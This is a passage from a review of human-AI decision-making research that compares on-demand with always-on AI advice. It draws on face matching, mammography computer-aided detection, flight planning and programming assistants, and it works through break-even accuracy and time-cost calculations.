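These results are evidence against the hope that people would examine advice more carefully if they had asked for it. However, the advice in the face-matching task was a single word, so they had little to examine.

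### Calculating the break-even point

Whether an on-demand display prevents more errors than it causes depends on how often the AI is right. The regression by Kokje and colleagues lets us estimate the AI accuracy at which on-demand and always-on displays would produce the same number of errors.

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so odds of 3 mean that 75% of answers are correct. When the AI was right and the display was always on, a typical participant's odds of answering a typical pair correctly were 21.58. The odds were 0.87 times this figure when the AI was right and the display was on-demand, and 0.11 times this figure when the AI was wrong and the display was always on. When the AI was wrong and the display was on-demand, the odds were 21.58 multiplied by 0.87, by 0.11 and by a further 1.61.

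| | Odds of a correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, always-on | 21.58 | 95.6% |
| AI right, on-demand | 21.58 × 0.87 = 18.77 | 94.9% |
| AI wrong, always-on | 21.58 × 0.11 = 2.37 | 70.4% |
| AI wrong, on-demand | 21.58 × 0.87 × 0.11 × 1.61 = 3.32 | 76.9% |

The always-on figures differ slightly from those in the previous table because they come from a separate regression.

Before rounding, the on-demand display costs 0.63 percentage points when the AI is right and gains 6.52 when it is wrong. If *a* is the share of cases on which the AI is right, the displays tie when:

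0.63 × *a* = 6.52 × (1 − *a*)

This gives *a* = 0.91. If the AI is right on more than about 91% of cases, the always-on display produces fewer errors, and below that the on-demand display does.

The experiment's AI was right 92.5% of the time. At that accuracy, the on-demand display would cause a net increase of only about one error per 1,000 pairs. It would add about 5.8 errors on the 925 pairs where the AI is right and prevent about 4.9 on the 75 where it is wrong. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, the on-demand display would, on balance, prevent about eight errors per 1,000 pairs. With one that was right 99% of the time, it would add between five and six.

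The 91% break-even point is far less certain than it looks. Rounding in the published odds ratios alone could put it anywhere from about 90% to 92%. More importantly, it describes a typical person judging a typical pair, but the total number of errors also depends on less able people and unusually hard pairs. The regression estimates how much people and pairs vary, and averaging over that variation lowers the break-even point to roughly 86%.

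The estimates are uncertain enough to allow almost any break-even level of AI accuracy. When the AI is right, the confidence interval for the on-demand display's effect runs from a 24% reduction in the odds of a correct answer to no reduction. When the AI is wrong, the display raises those odds by about 40%, but a rough interval for the increase runs from approximately zero to a doubling. If the true gain is zero, always-on advice is at least as good at every level of AI accuracy, whereas if the true loss is zero, the on-demand display is.

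Designers also can't apply the figure to another tool. Similar arithmetic with the combined results for the meal experiment gives a break-even point of about 79%, close to that AI's accuracy of 75%. When two displays produce nearly equal overall accuracy, the calculated break-even point is usually near the accuracy of the AI in the experiment, so it mainly restates the tie. With a much better or worse AI, people would probably ask at a different rate and trust the answers to a different degree, which would change all four percentages in the calculation.

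The method is still useful for a pilot study of a real tool. A designer can measure users' accuracy with each display, separately for right and wrong advice, then calculate how the balance would change if the AI became slightly better or worse. If the AI is close to the break-even point, improving it could turn an on-demand display from an advantage into a disadvantage.

### When some errors cost more

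Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed or optional advice may be more useful in high-risk work such as passport control or healthcare, where scepticism is better than automatic acceptance. They also point out that missing correct advice is the greater concern when the AI is much more accurate than people, as it often is in face matching. Passport control is high-risk work that involves face matching, so high stakes alone don't favour hiding the AI's advice.

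The relative harm of the errors matters more. At 92.5% accuracy, an on-demand display would break even if each error it prevented did about 1.2 times as much harm as each error it added. With the figures averaged over people and pairs, the ratio would have to be about two. The ratio could be that high if the AI's wrong verdicts mostly let impostors through, while the errors people make without its help mostly send honest travellers for a second check. If missing the AI's correct warnings also let impostors through, the case for hiding its advice until asked would be much weaker.

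The tradeoff was reversed in the third face-matching experiment, which showed the AI's verdict only when it contradicted the user's first answer. People were more accurate than with always-on advice when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Their average accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's 92.5%, but again not significantly different overall from accuracy with always-on advice.

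### When the advice is almost always wrong

If an on-demand display protects people from bad advice, the protection should be easiest to see when nearly all of the advice is bad. Marcoccia and colleagues came close to testing this in their experiments on film questions. In their third study, people could ask for the AI's answer to each of six questions. The fourth study was otherwise the same but showed the answer automatically.

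Without money at stake, people got 11% of the questions right when they had to ask for the AI's answer and 7% when it appeared automatically. When they could win or lose money on each question, the figures were 16% and 14%. People without AI got 27 or 28% right in both studies. Showing the advice on demand therefore recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other, so the comparison is weaker than the one in the face-matching experiment. But the groups without AI performed almost identically in the two studies, which makes it less likely that the people in one study knew more about films.

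Request rates can explain roughly the whole advantage. Without money at stake, people asked for advice on 88% of the questions. If they did as badly as people with automatic advice on those questions, and as well as people without AI on the other 12%, they would get about 10% right overall, close to the actual 11%. With money at stake, they asked on about 76% of the questions, and the same calculation gives 17%, against an actual 16%. There is no sign in these figures that having to ask made people more critical of the advice they then saw. Hiding the advice until people asked seems to have helped only on the questions where they didn't ask.

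People were also almost equally willing to admit ignorance with either display. Without money at stake, they left 2% of questions unanswered with on-request advice and 1% with automatic advice, compared with about a third without AI. With money at stake, the figures with AI were 8% and 7%.

A request button is therefore weak protection against overreliance when people know little about a subject and have no reason to suspect the AI, because they have good reason to press it. In the face-matching experiment, people could usually judge the pair themselves and left most of the AI's verdicts hidden, so the button could do more to protect them.

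### Poor suggestions in flight planning

Researchers compared requested and automatic advice long before current AI systems. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested software for rerouting aircraft in flight, for example to avoid a storm. Thirty airline pilots, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying, each used one of three versions.

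With the first version, pilots drew routes on a map and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time. With the second, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The third version had the same tools but also suggested a route automatically as soon as the computer detected a problem with the original. Comparing the second and third versions is close to comparing on-demand and always-on advice.

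All of the pilots worked through the same four cases. Layton and colleagues designed the third so that the computer would suggest a poor route. The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, but experienced pilots know that a storm may not move as predicted. The researchers wanted to see whether pilots who received the suggestion automatically would adopt the computer's framing of the problem and fail to use that knowledge.

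*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, states in its abstract that one of the designs led four times as many pilots to accept a poor route change. The abstract does not name the design. With ten pilots per version, a fourfold difference could mean four pilots compared with one, which could easily happen by chance.

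Pilots using the on-request version also had to set limits on acceptable turbulence and rain before the computer suggested anything. Setting those limits requires at least some thought about the problem, whereas someone can reveal a face-matching verdict without looking at the faces. A designer who wants requests to encourage thinking could similarly have users state what they want the AI to consider. But this would make asking slower, and users would probably ask less often.

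### Choosing the kind of help for each case

A system could also choose when to show its advice. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, a method by which a program learns which actions lead to the best results. The program could show a recommendation with an explanation, show an explanation alone, provide a recommendation and explanation only on request, or offer no help.

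Participants read about a fictional person's health, goals and preferences and chose the better of two sets of exercises. The researchers first collected data from 142 people who received the different kinds of help at random. The program then divided the decisions into 64 types of situation, based on whether the AI was right, the person's need for cognition, what they already knew, and which consideration decided the question, such as safety or a medical condition. To maximise accuracy, it chose the kind of help that had led to the most correct answers in each type of situation.

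When the AI was right, the program mostly showed the AI's recommendation and explanation. When the AI was wrong, the program usually offered no help to people with a high need for cognition, and either no help or help on request to people with a low need for cognition.

This may be because, in the initial data, people with a low need for cognition asked to see the hidden recommendation only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for those with a high one. For the first group, hiding the recommendation was not very different from removing it. The program had learned to use the button in a way that kept wrong advice from people who rarely ask, but this would keep correct advice from them too.

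A rough calculation shows how much accuracy these users could lose if they saw recommendations only on request. Suppose a user is right 59% of the time alone, the AI is right 75% of the time, and the user follows every recommendation they see. If their requests are unrelated to how hard a case is, their accuracy would be about 62% if they asked on 21% of cases and about 67% if they asked on 52%, compared with 75% if they always saw the recommendation. Asking at the right moments would reduce the loss, but a user who would make 41 mistakes in 100 cases and asks on only 20 of those cases would get no help with at least 21 of the mistakes.

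The researchers tested the program's choices in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people were more accurate when the program chose the help than when they always saw the recommendation and explanation. Some groups did better than the AI. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time with the program's help, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In the second, people with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

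These gains depended on information that a real system would not have about whether each recommendation was right. The program improved accuracy largely by withholding the wrong ones. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that this was unrealistic. A real system with that information could recommend the other set of exercises instead of hiding its advice, since there were only two sets to choose from.

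The experiments also had no group that received help on request for every question, so they don't provide the direct comparison missing from the 2021 results. They do suggest that the system, rather than the user, could decide when to show advice. A real tool would have to base that decision on an estimate of its own uncertainty. It would automatically show wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and hide correct advice when the AI was needlessly unsure.

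## Medical images: detection marks the reader calls up

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that scans a medical image and marks regions that may contain a tumour. It has long served as a second check for radiologists in mammography, the X-ray screening of breasts for cancer. According to the review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, CAD use with digital screening mammograms in the United States rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. Radiologists call examining an image "reading" it, so studies call the people who do it readers.

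Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious regions in an image, and one mammogram can have several marks. An always-on display shows them all from the start. An answer-first display shows them only after the reader has examined the image without help, as US regulators require (Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*). Interactive CAD hides each mark until the reader clicks on its region. The region's outline then appears, usually with a score for how suspicious it is.

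### Overlooked and misjudged findings

Readers miss some cancers because they overlook them and others because they judge them harmless. Interactive CAD can help only with the second kind, because a reader who overlooks a tumour has no reason to click on it. Someone matching faces, by contrast, can press a key to see the AI's answer without having noticed anything odd about the photographs.

Readers misjudge correct marks often enough to matter. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), eight British readers re-examined about 10,000 old mammograms, first alone and then with all the software's marks. The software correctly marked a cancer in 119 cases. Readers recommended further tests in 97 of them and dismissed the other 22. Some of those 22 cancers may have been very faint, because the 119 included 39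 that doctors had diagnosed only later.

Clicks can also help researchers distinguish the two kinds of miss, which was the aim of *Analysis of Observer Performance Based on Probing Patterns* (Karssemeijer, Samulski and colleagues, 2008). A reader has misjudged a tumour if they click on it but don't report it, and may have overlooked it if they never click on it.

### Asking for all the marks at once

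Kunar tested a different kind of request, which revealed every mark on the image and so could also help with cancers the reader had overlooked. The 20 participants in the first experiment came from the University of Warwick's participant pool, had an average age of 19 and had no previous training in reading mammograms. Each judged 1,000 mammograms with each display, and 100 of these contained a tumour that Kunar had added. Tumours were therefore more common than in real screening, which finds cancer in fewer than 1% of cases. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In an earlier experiment that Kunar cites, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30% when their frequency fell from 50% to 1%.

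In the always-on condition, a red box appeared with the mammogram if the software had marked anything. In the on-request condition, participants first said whether they saw a cancer and then chose whether to check with CAD. If they chose to check, the mammogram reappeared with any marks, and they answered again.

Participants asked for the marks on 34.3% of the images. They asked slightly more often on images with a cancer (about 40%) than on those without (about 35%), but the difference was not significant. Overall, with marks on request, participants missed 32% of cancers and raised false alarms on 17% of cancer-free images. With always-on marks, they missed 26% of cancers and raised false alarms on 30% of cancer-free images.

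| Type of image | Images per 1,000 | Marks on request compared with always-on marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 60 | More cancers missed |
| Cancer, with the mark in the wrong place | 20 | No significant difference |
| Cancer, no mark | 20 | No significant difference |
| No cancer, false mark | 225 | Fewer false alarms |
| No cancer, no mark | 675 | Fewer false alarms |

If the overall percentages apply evenly to all the images, marks on request led to about 6 more missed cancers and 117 fewer false alarms per 1,000 images. But there are reasons to doubt these figures.

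False alarms also fell on images that had no marks, which haste might explain but hiding false marks cannot. Kunar discarded 14.3% of the data because the responses took less than 200 milliseconds, too short to search a mammogram, or more than 30 seconds. One person was excluded for answering in less than 200 milliseconds on 82.5% of the on-request trials. If participants also rushed some of the remaining trials and answered "no cancer" by default, they would miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms whatever the marks showed. The error rates suggest that people needed more evidence before reporting a cancer when marks were on request, but Kunar's statistical measure of how much evidence they needed suggests the opposite.

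Kunar also looked separately at the images on which participants had asked for the marks. When the mark was false, they raised more false alarms than with the always-on display. This fits the pattern in face matching, but the selection effect could explain it here too.

A second experiment, also with 20 people, compared always-on marks with marks that always appeared after a first answer. Participants missed 21% of cancers with the answer-first display and 29% with the always-on one, with no significant difference in false alarms. With the answer-first display, they missed more cancers when the mark was correct (11%, compared with 6%) but fewer when the mark was in the wrong place. Some of that improvement may not be real. Participants reported only whether a cancer was present, so someone who had found nothing and then believed a misplaced mark would get credit for finding the cancer.

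Kunar concludes that clinics should show marks after a first reading by default, partly because people missed 21% of cancers that way, compared with 32% when they had to request the marks. Those figures come from separate experiments, and Kunar had urged participants in the second to take their time. But the miss rates with always-on marks were similar in the two experiments, so extra care probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A simpler explanation is that participants didn't request the marks, and so never saw them, on about two thirds of the images.

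How far this applies to radiologists is uncertain. Participants in the second experiment averaged 1.3 seconds on their first answer and half a second on their second, while the readers in the mammography studies below spent more than a minute on each case.

### Clicking on a region for a score

Samulski and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, tested interactive CAD with four screening radiologists and five other people with experience reading mammograms. The nine readers read 120 cases, once with interactive CAD and once without CAD. Forty of the cases contained a cancer that the original screening had missed.

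Readers marked anything suspicious and gave it a score from 0 to 100. From these scores, the researchers calculated how many cancers each reader would have found at different thresholds for recalling a patient. Screening programmes usually recall fewer than 10% of healthy patients, so the researchers averaged the results over thresholds that kept the reader below that rate. By this measure, readers found 25.1% of the cancers alone and 34.8% with interactive CAD, a significant improvement. Average reading time was 84.7 seconds per case without CAD and 85.9 seconds with it.

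Most of the improvement came from the non-radiologists, who went from 25.2% to 39.2%. The radiologists went from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four did worse with CAD. Samulski and colleagues also calculated that the radiologists would have found 32.7% of the cancers if a formula had averaged each reader's unaided scores with the software's, slightly more than they found with CAD. With only four radiologists, the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that they gave the software's scores too little weight. The researchers think more training would help.

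This study shows that interactive CAD can be better than no CAD, but it had no group with always-on marks. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to comparing interactive with always-on marks. Nine screening radiologists and three trainees read 200 cases, 80 of them with cancer, once with interactive CAD and once with conventional marks that appeared after a first reading. Their average accuracy, measured at false-alarm rates of up to 20%, rose from 0.57 without help to 0.62 with interactive CAD, but did not change with conventional marks.

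The reported significance test (p = 0.009) compares interactive CAD with unaided reading, not with conventional marks. The two CAD displays also differed in more than the need to click. *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, an AuntMinnieEurope trade report on the study, says that only the interactive marks had scores, which indicate how seriously to take each mark. The conventional marks also appeared after readers had recorded their findings, whereas the interactive marks were available while they were still deciding. The advantage could therefore have come from the scores, the timing or the clicking. Showing the same scores automatically to a third group would have helped to separate these explanations.

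The results also seem to conflict with Kunar's, but the requests were different. Kunar's participants could ask about a whole image after answering, but often didn't. Readers using interactive CAD asked about a particular spot while deciding what it was. Kunar suggests two further reasons: cancers were much more common in the study by Hupse and colleagues, and readers there may have used the marks more.

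### Tumours that nobody clicks on

The software in the 2010 study marked 587 regions, of which 41 were on cancers and 546 were false. The average reader clicked on about 33 of the correct marks (81%) and 272 of the false ones (50%). Having to click therefore halved the number of false marks that readers saw, and they still saw most of the correct ones. But nearly nine in ten of the marks they revealed were false, so a reader who treated every revealed mark as a reason to recall the patient would have recalled far too many patients.

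The average reader left eight correct marks unrevealed. About three were on cancers the reader reported anyway, and the other five were on cancers the reader neither clicked on nor reported. Samulski and colleagues conclude that readers overlooked at most 12% of the cancers, which would make misjudgement the larger problem. This figure covers only the cancers the software had marked. It may also be lower than in ordinary screening, because readers knew roughly how many cases had cancer and had to mark at least one finding in every case that was not obviously normal.

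Readers also differed greatly in how much they clicked. One radiologist revealed 176 of the 587 marks and another revealed 444.

Overlooking was a much bigger problem in *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020). In the first of two experiments, 42 people with no expertise searched artificial images that resembled breast tissue for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer. They found 67.3% of the clusters without CAD and 65.7% with interactive CAD. They also placed slightly fewer false marks of their own with CAD, but neither difference was significant.

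The software had marked 36 of the 40 clusters that each person searched for with CAD, but the typical participant revealed only 15 of those marks. After revealing a correct mark, participants reported a cluster there 93% of the time. By a rough calculation, participants missed about 14 of the 40 clusters, and only about one of these had a mark that they had seen and rejected. They missed nearly all the others without seeing a mark, so better scores or explanations next to the marks would have made little difference.

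Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that their participants had little idea where to click because the images lacked normal anatomy. Trained readers know where tumours tend to appear and what healthy tissue looks like, which may be why those in the 2010 study revealed far more of the correct marks.

Participants also seem to have treated the absence of a mark as advice. They typically clicked on more than 100 places where the software had marked nothing, and reported a cluster in only 1.2% of them. This may have prevented some false alarms, but when the software has missed a tumour, a reader who correctly suspects the region, clicks on it and sees no mark may drop a finding they would otherwise have reported. A test of interactive CAD should therefore count clicks that reveal no mark as advice the reader has seen, and record how often that advice was wrong.

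Samulski and colleagues propose a final check for overlooked tumours, in which the software shows the most suspicious marks that the reader has not clicked on. The check would have to be selective, because most unrevealed marks are false. In their study, the average reader left unrevealed about 274 false marks and only five marks on cancers that they had also failed to report. Showing all of these would have produced about 55 false marks for each overlooked cancer.

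### Newer systems combine several displays

Deep-learning systems, which learn to recognise tumours from large collections of mammograms, have since become much more accurate. In an experiment published in 2019, one of them, Transpara from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave radiologists three kinds of help. They could click on a region to see a score from 1 to 100. They could also see conventional marks, with a threshold strict enough that false marks for soft-tissue abnormalities appeared only about once in 50 images. The third kind of help, a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination, was always visible.

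Fourteen American radiologists read 240 examinations, 100 of them with cancer, once with this help and once without. Their accuracy rose from 0.87 without help to 0.89 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With help, they were about as accurate as the AI alone. They detected 86% of the cancers with help and 83% without, and correctly cleared 79% of the other cases with help and 77% without. The gain in clearing cases was not quite statistically significant. Reading an examination took an average of 149 seconds with help and 146 without, and this difference was not significant either. ScreenPoint paid for the study.

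The radiologists had all three kinds of help at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from clicking. The changes in reading time suggest that the automatic score for the whole examination had an effect of its own. Compared with reading without AI, radiologists read low-scoring examinations 11% faster and high-scoring ones 2% more slowly.

Other display features can matter as much as the AI's findings. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* reports a test with breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of images through the breast rather than one flat image. AI support cut reading time by 11% on average, but the reduction was 19% when radiologists also had a flat summary image and interactive navigation, and only 4% when they had neither. A designer who saw only the average could easily credit the wrong feature.

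More recent papers describe systems that still score each suspicious region, but they do not test whether radiologists should have to ask for the score. In *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025), Transpara marked at most two lesions per breast and labelled each as low, intermediate or elevated risk. Hiding so few marks would reduce clutter much less than it did in 2010, when the software made about two false marks per image.

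Radiologists also often see the AI's findings without asking for them. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes a screening programme in which ten radiologists had the findings in view as they read examinations in 2021 and 2022. In the experiment described in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, marks, their scores and an overall score were available during the reading.

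An overall score can also reveal part of what an interactive display hides. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* (2026) explains that Transpara bases its score for the examination on the highest-scoring region. A reader who sees a 10 therefore knows, before clicking anywhere, that the software has found a very suspicious region. This could prompt the reader to search again for an overlooked tumour, although the score doesn't show where to look.

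Du-Crow and colleagues tested this idea in their second experiment, in which 43 people used interactive CAD with and without an overall score for each image. With the score, they spent about two seconds longer on each image and found 67.1% of the clusters instead of 64.1%, not a significant improvement. On images with a score of 8 or more, they placed at least a third more false marks than on the same images without the score. The researchers had given such scores to 18 of the 60 images without a cluster. High scores on healthy images are also common in screening with Transpara, which gives each score from 1 to 10 to roughly a tenth of all mammograms. About 30% of women screened would therefore get a score of 8 or more, although fewer than 1% have cancer.

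## Time, interruption and what users prefer

An on-demand display can save users time because they have less to read, or slow them down because they do more of the work themselves. Researchers have hardly measured which effect is larger. Buçinca and colleagues did not include decision time among the measures in their meal experiment, and report only that the whole session, with 26 meals and some questionnaires, took 15 minutes on average across all the designs. The main text of the face-matching study by Kokje and colleagues also does not compare decision times between the on-demand and always-on displays. In a mammography study, reading took about as long with interactive CAD as without CAD, but the study had no always-on display.

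Lu and colleagues did measure time, but they hid a second opinion rather than the AI's verdict. A second opinion that was always visible significantly lengthened decisions only when it came from peers who agreed with the AI on about half of the reviews or fewer. Each second opinion was a few words long, so people probably spent the extra time resolving disagreements rather than reading. When people had to request the second opinion, decisions took no longer than in the group that had none. This is weak evidence that asking is quick, because most people never asked. The researchers also discarded the slowest 5% of decisions, which could include many where people stopped to ask.

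### Where the time goes

With an on-demand display, the average time per case has three parts:

on-demand time = *w* + *d* + *q* × *r*

Here *w* is the time the user spends on their own work on the case, *d* is the time spent deciding whether to ask, *q* is the request rate, and *r* is the time it takes to reveal, read and weigh the advice. With an always-on display, the user reads the advice every time but may do less work on the case, so the total time is *v* + *r*, where *v* is the time spent on that work with the advice in view.

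The on-demand display is therefore faster when the reading time it saves, (1 − *q*) × *r*, is greater than the time it adds, (*w* − *v*) + *d*. The two examples below use invented figures, including a request rate of 25% in both.

| Seconds per case | Loan application with a written AI assessment | Photo check with a one-word verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Own work, advice hidden (*w*) | 90 | 10 |
| Own work, advice visible (*v*) | 90 | 4 |
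| Deciding whether to ask (*d*) | 2 | 1 |
| Reading and weighing the advice (*r*) | 40 | 1 |
| **Total, on-demand** | **102** | **11.25** |
| **Total, always-on** | **130** | **5** |

The loan officer works through the whole application whether or not the AI's assessment is displayed, so hiding a long assessment until the officer asks for it saves 28 seconds per case. Hiding it would save some time as long as the officer asked for it in fewer than 95% of cases. The person checking photos loses about six seconds per case when the verdict is hidden, and would lose almost as much if they never asked for it, because they can look at the faces less carefully when the verdict is visible.

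Users spend those six seconds on the thinking that the on-demand display is meant to encourage, so the time is wasted only if the thinking doesn't catch any errors. The loan officer's time saving could also be misleading. If hiding the assessment led to one extra mistake per 100 applications, and each mistake took an hour to correct, the corrections would add an average of 36 seconds per application, which is more than the officer saved.

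A pilot study can measure how long users spend on each case by recording when the case opens, when the user asks for advice and when they submit an answer. It should time cases with and without a request separately, because people tend to ask when they are unsure, and those cases may take longer anyway. The time spent deciding whether to ask is harder to isolate, since a user who pauses may also be thinking about the case.

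### The cost of help in a puzzle

The puzzle experiment by Luo and colleagues gives some idea of how long people pause around a request. Its 66 participants had to slide vehicles around a small grid until a red car could get out. A third had a help button and chose how many moves the AI should make. Another third chose in advance how long they could be inactive before the AI stepped in. The rest had no AI.

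People with the button paused for an average of 4.7 seconds before asking for help, longer than about 92% of the pauses between their own moves in the same puzzle. After the AI finished, they waited another 4.4 seconds before the next move. They asked for six or seven moves at a time on average, and the AI took at most a second over each. The two pauses together therefore lasted longer than the help, although people were presumably also using them to think about the puzzle.

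Participants started each puzzle with a budget of $3, which fell by one cent per second and by five cents for every move the AI made. They received their average remaining budget as a bonus, so an AI move was worth buying only if they would have needed more than five or six seconds to find and make an equally good one.

People with AI help wasted fewer moves, but they got no further in the puzzles than people without it. They also tended to finish with less money, although the difference was significant only for the timer group (p = 0.049, against 0.08 for the button group). Luo and colleagues conclude that participants had trouble judging when help was worth its cost. The AI always followed the shortest solution, so bad advice cannot explain this. But participants did not know how many moves a puzzle needed, and therefore had little basis for judging what help would save them. Charging for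 advice may make users ask less often without making them better at choosing when to ask.

### Requested and unprompted help in programming

In longer tasks such as programming, the alternative to help on request is what researchers call proactive assistance, in which the AI makes suggestions unprompted while the person works. These tasks often have no single AI verdict that could be hidden until the user asks for it.

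In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared a chat assistant that only answered programmers' questions with versions that also made suggestions based on their code. Programmers completed 12 to 18% more tasks with the proactive versions. But when the suggestions came more often, the share of participants who preferred the proactive assistant fell by half, even though they still got more done.

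In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 programmers use three versions of an assistant. The first responded only to requests. The second sent messages and edited the code on its own initiative when its rules indicated a natural break in the work. Programmers understood its responses faster, but it disrupted their work and they found it hard to follow what it was doing. The third was also proactive, but it showed the AI's cursor moving through the code and attached conversations to particular lines, which significantly reduced the disruption. Some participants still felt they understood their own code less well and worried about maintaining it later.

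Programmers can spend less time reading each response but more time reading overall. If the time per response fell from 30 seconds to 20 but the assistant sent twice as many responses, total reading time would rise by a third. Any benefit would then have to come from the work the extra responses save.

These experiments also don't closely test a request button, because programmers using the request-only assistants generally had to write out what they wanted. A proactive assistant removes that effort, but so would a button that requested a suggestion based on the code already on the screen. Neither comparison separates the benefit of unprompted help from the benefit of not having to write a request.

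Chen and colleagues built a proactive assistant that first showed each suggestion as a one-sentence summary. The programmer could ignore the summary or expand it to see the full suggestion. A decision tool could present a long explanation in the same way. This would not work for a verdict of "match" or "mismatch", because any useful summary would reveal the verdict.

### Help after failure

Unprompted help can be unwelcome even when its content is useful. *Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026) studied ten people with computer science degrees as they played a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. An AI assistant commented whenever a player linked two puzzle elements, unless the player turned this feature off. For comparison, the players also used a tool that showed other people's solutions without AI commentary.

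Most players looked for help only after failing repeatedly. Four of the ten complained about the assistant's interruptions, and at least five minimised it or stopped using it. Several players who disliked the interruptions valued the explanations they had asked for. Average frustration was higher with the assistant than with the other tool (56.5 against 43.2), but with only ten players this difference is weak evidence. Some players also found the comments generic, and one received a comment about an element they had already removed.

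The study did not test the same assistant giving advice only on request, so it cannot show how much better that would have worked. Its assistant was also an extreme case, because it commented on unfinished moves and never paused between messages. The results are stronger evidence against commenting on everything than against all unprompted help.

Asking for advice after repeated failure makes sense in a game, where players can see that a solution has failed. In many other decisions, people can't see when they have made a mistake. For example, a border guard who wrongly accepts a passport photograph sees the traveller walk away, just as after a correct decision. People who wait for signs of failure before asking may therefore use an on-demand display badly in such decisions, even if they use it well in a game.

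How people approach a task may also affect the kind of help they want. Luo and colleagues asked the participants who had worked without AI when they would have liked help. Of the 12 who had planned their moves systematically, ten preferred to ask for it. Of the nine who had used trial and error, five preferred help that appeared after failed attempts. The groups were small and were describing help they never received, but their answers suggest that a single setting won't suit everyone.

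### Letting users choose

A tool could let users decide how far the AI may intervene. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes a prototype that follows a person's screen, speech and mouse movements and decides about every 15 seconds whether to help. Users can let it help directly, limit it to offering help, or keep it silent until they ask. These settings are upper limits, so an AI with permission to help directly can still just offer help or stay silent.

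Sixteen people used the prototype while exploring a public dashboard of data on fatal police use of force in the United States. At the end of a 90-minute session, they said which setting they would want on their own computer:

| Preferred setting | Participants |
|---|---|
| Direct help | 7 |
| Offers of help | 4 |
| Silence until asked | 2 |
| Depends on the situation | 3 |

People who preferred offers of help wanted to finish their own thinking before they saw the AI's advice. Among those who preferred direct help, one thought that approving each offer would become "tedious and annoying". Even as a compromise, offers still require the user to stop and respond.

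Only two people chose to have the AI stay silent until asked, the setting closest to an on-demand display. One of them still wanted it to step in if they were badly misreading the data, an exception similar to the red alerts at Penda.

The numbers may overstate demand for direct help, because every session started with that setting and the dashboard was new to the participants. Two of them said they would want direct help with something unfamiliar but only offers of help once they knew it well. Khan and colleagues did not measure whether any setting led people to understand the data better.

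The prototype also logged the occasions when the AI had assessed whether to help but offered nothing. One participant imagined working through a task undisturbed and reviewing the log afterwards. An on-demand display could similarly list, at the end of a shift, the cases where advice the user hadn't seen contradicted their answer. Users would learn what they miss by not asking, without being interrupted while they work. But some of the contradictions would be the AI's mistakes, and the list would come too late for irreversible decisions.

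### What people like and what helps them

Buçinca and colleagues collected the most relevant ratings of hidden advice, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Like their accuracy results, their ratings for the forcing designs combine the on-demand, answer-first and delayed displays.

| Average agreement | No AI | Always-on designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
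| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Only complexity ratings differed significantly between the always-on and forcing designs. People found the task no harder when the system held back the advice, and they preferred both kinds of design to working without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but there could still be differences that the averages don't show. For example, a 30-second wait may annoy people far more than a button does.

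According to the paper's abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The averages above give this only limited support. The correlations are clearer. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted it more or liked the system more made worse decisions. This may reflect differences between people rather than between displays, because someone who trusts the AI is likely to copy it however the advice appears. People who liked the system more were also worse at finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient when the AI was right, so a high rating did not indicate that the system was helping someone decide well.

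People's preferences didn't match their performance in the experiments on longer tasks either. Programmers came to dislike frequent suggestions, even though these helped them finish more work. In the puzzle experiment, people rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 with the timer and 4.1 with the button, although they performed equally well with both. That difference in ratings is uncertain, because it became significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. The type of display could have influenced both, so the adjusted comparison is less reliable than a simple one between randomly assigned groups.

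Ratings are more useful for predicting whether people will keep using a tool, which matters because a display can't prevent errors once staff stop using it. But these ratings all come from single sessions, and habits can change a great deal over time, as they did at Penda. A designer who wants to know whether staff will accept an on-demand display should track their use of it over several months and measure their errors separately.
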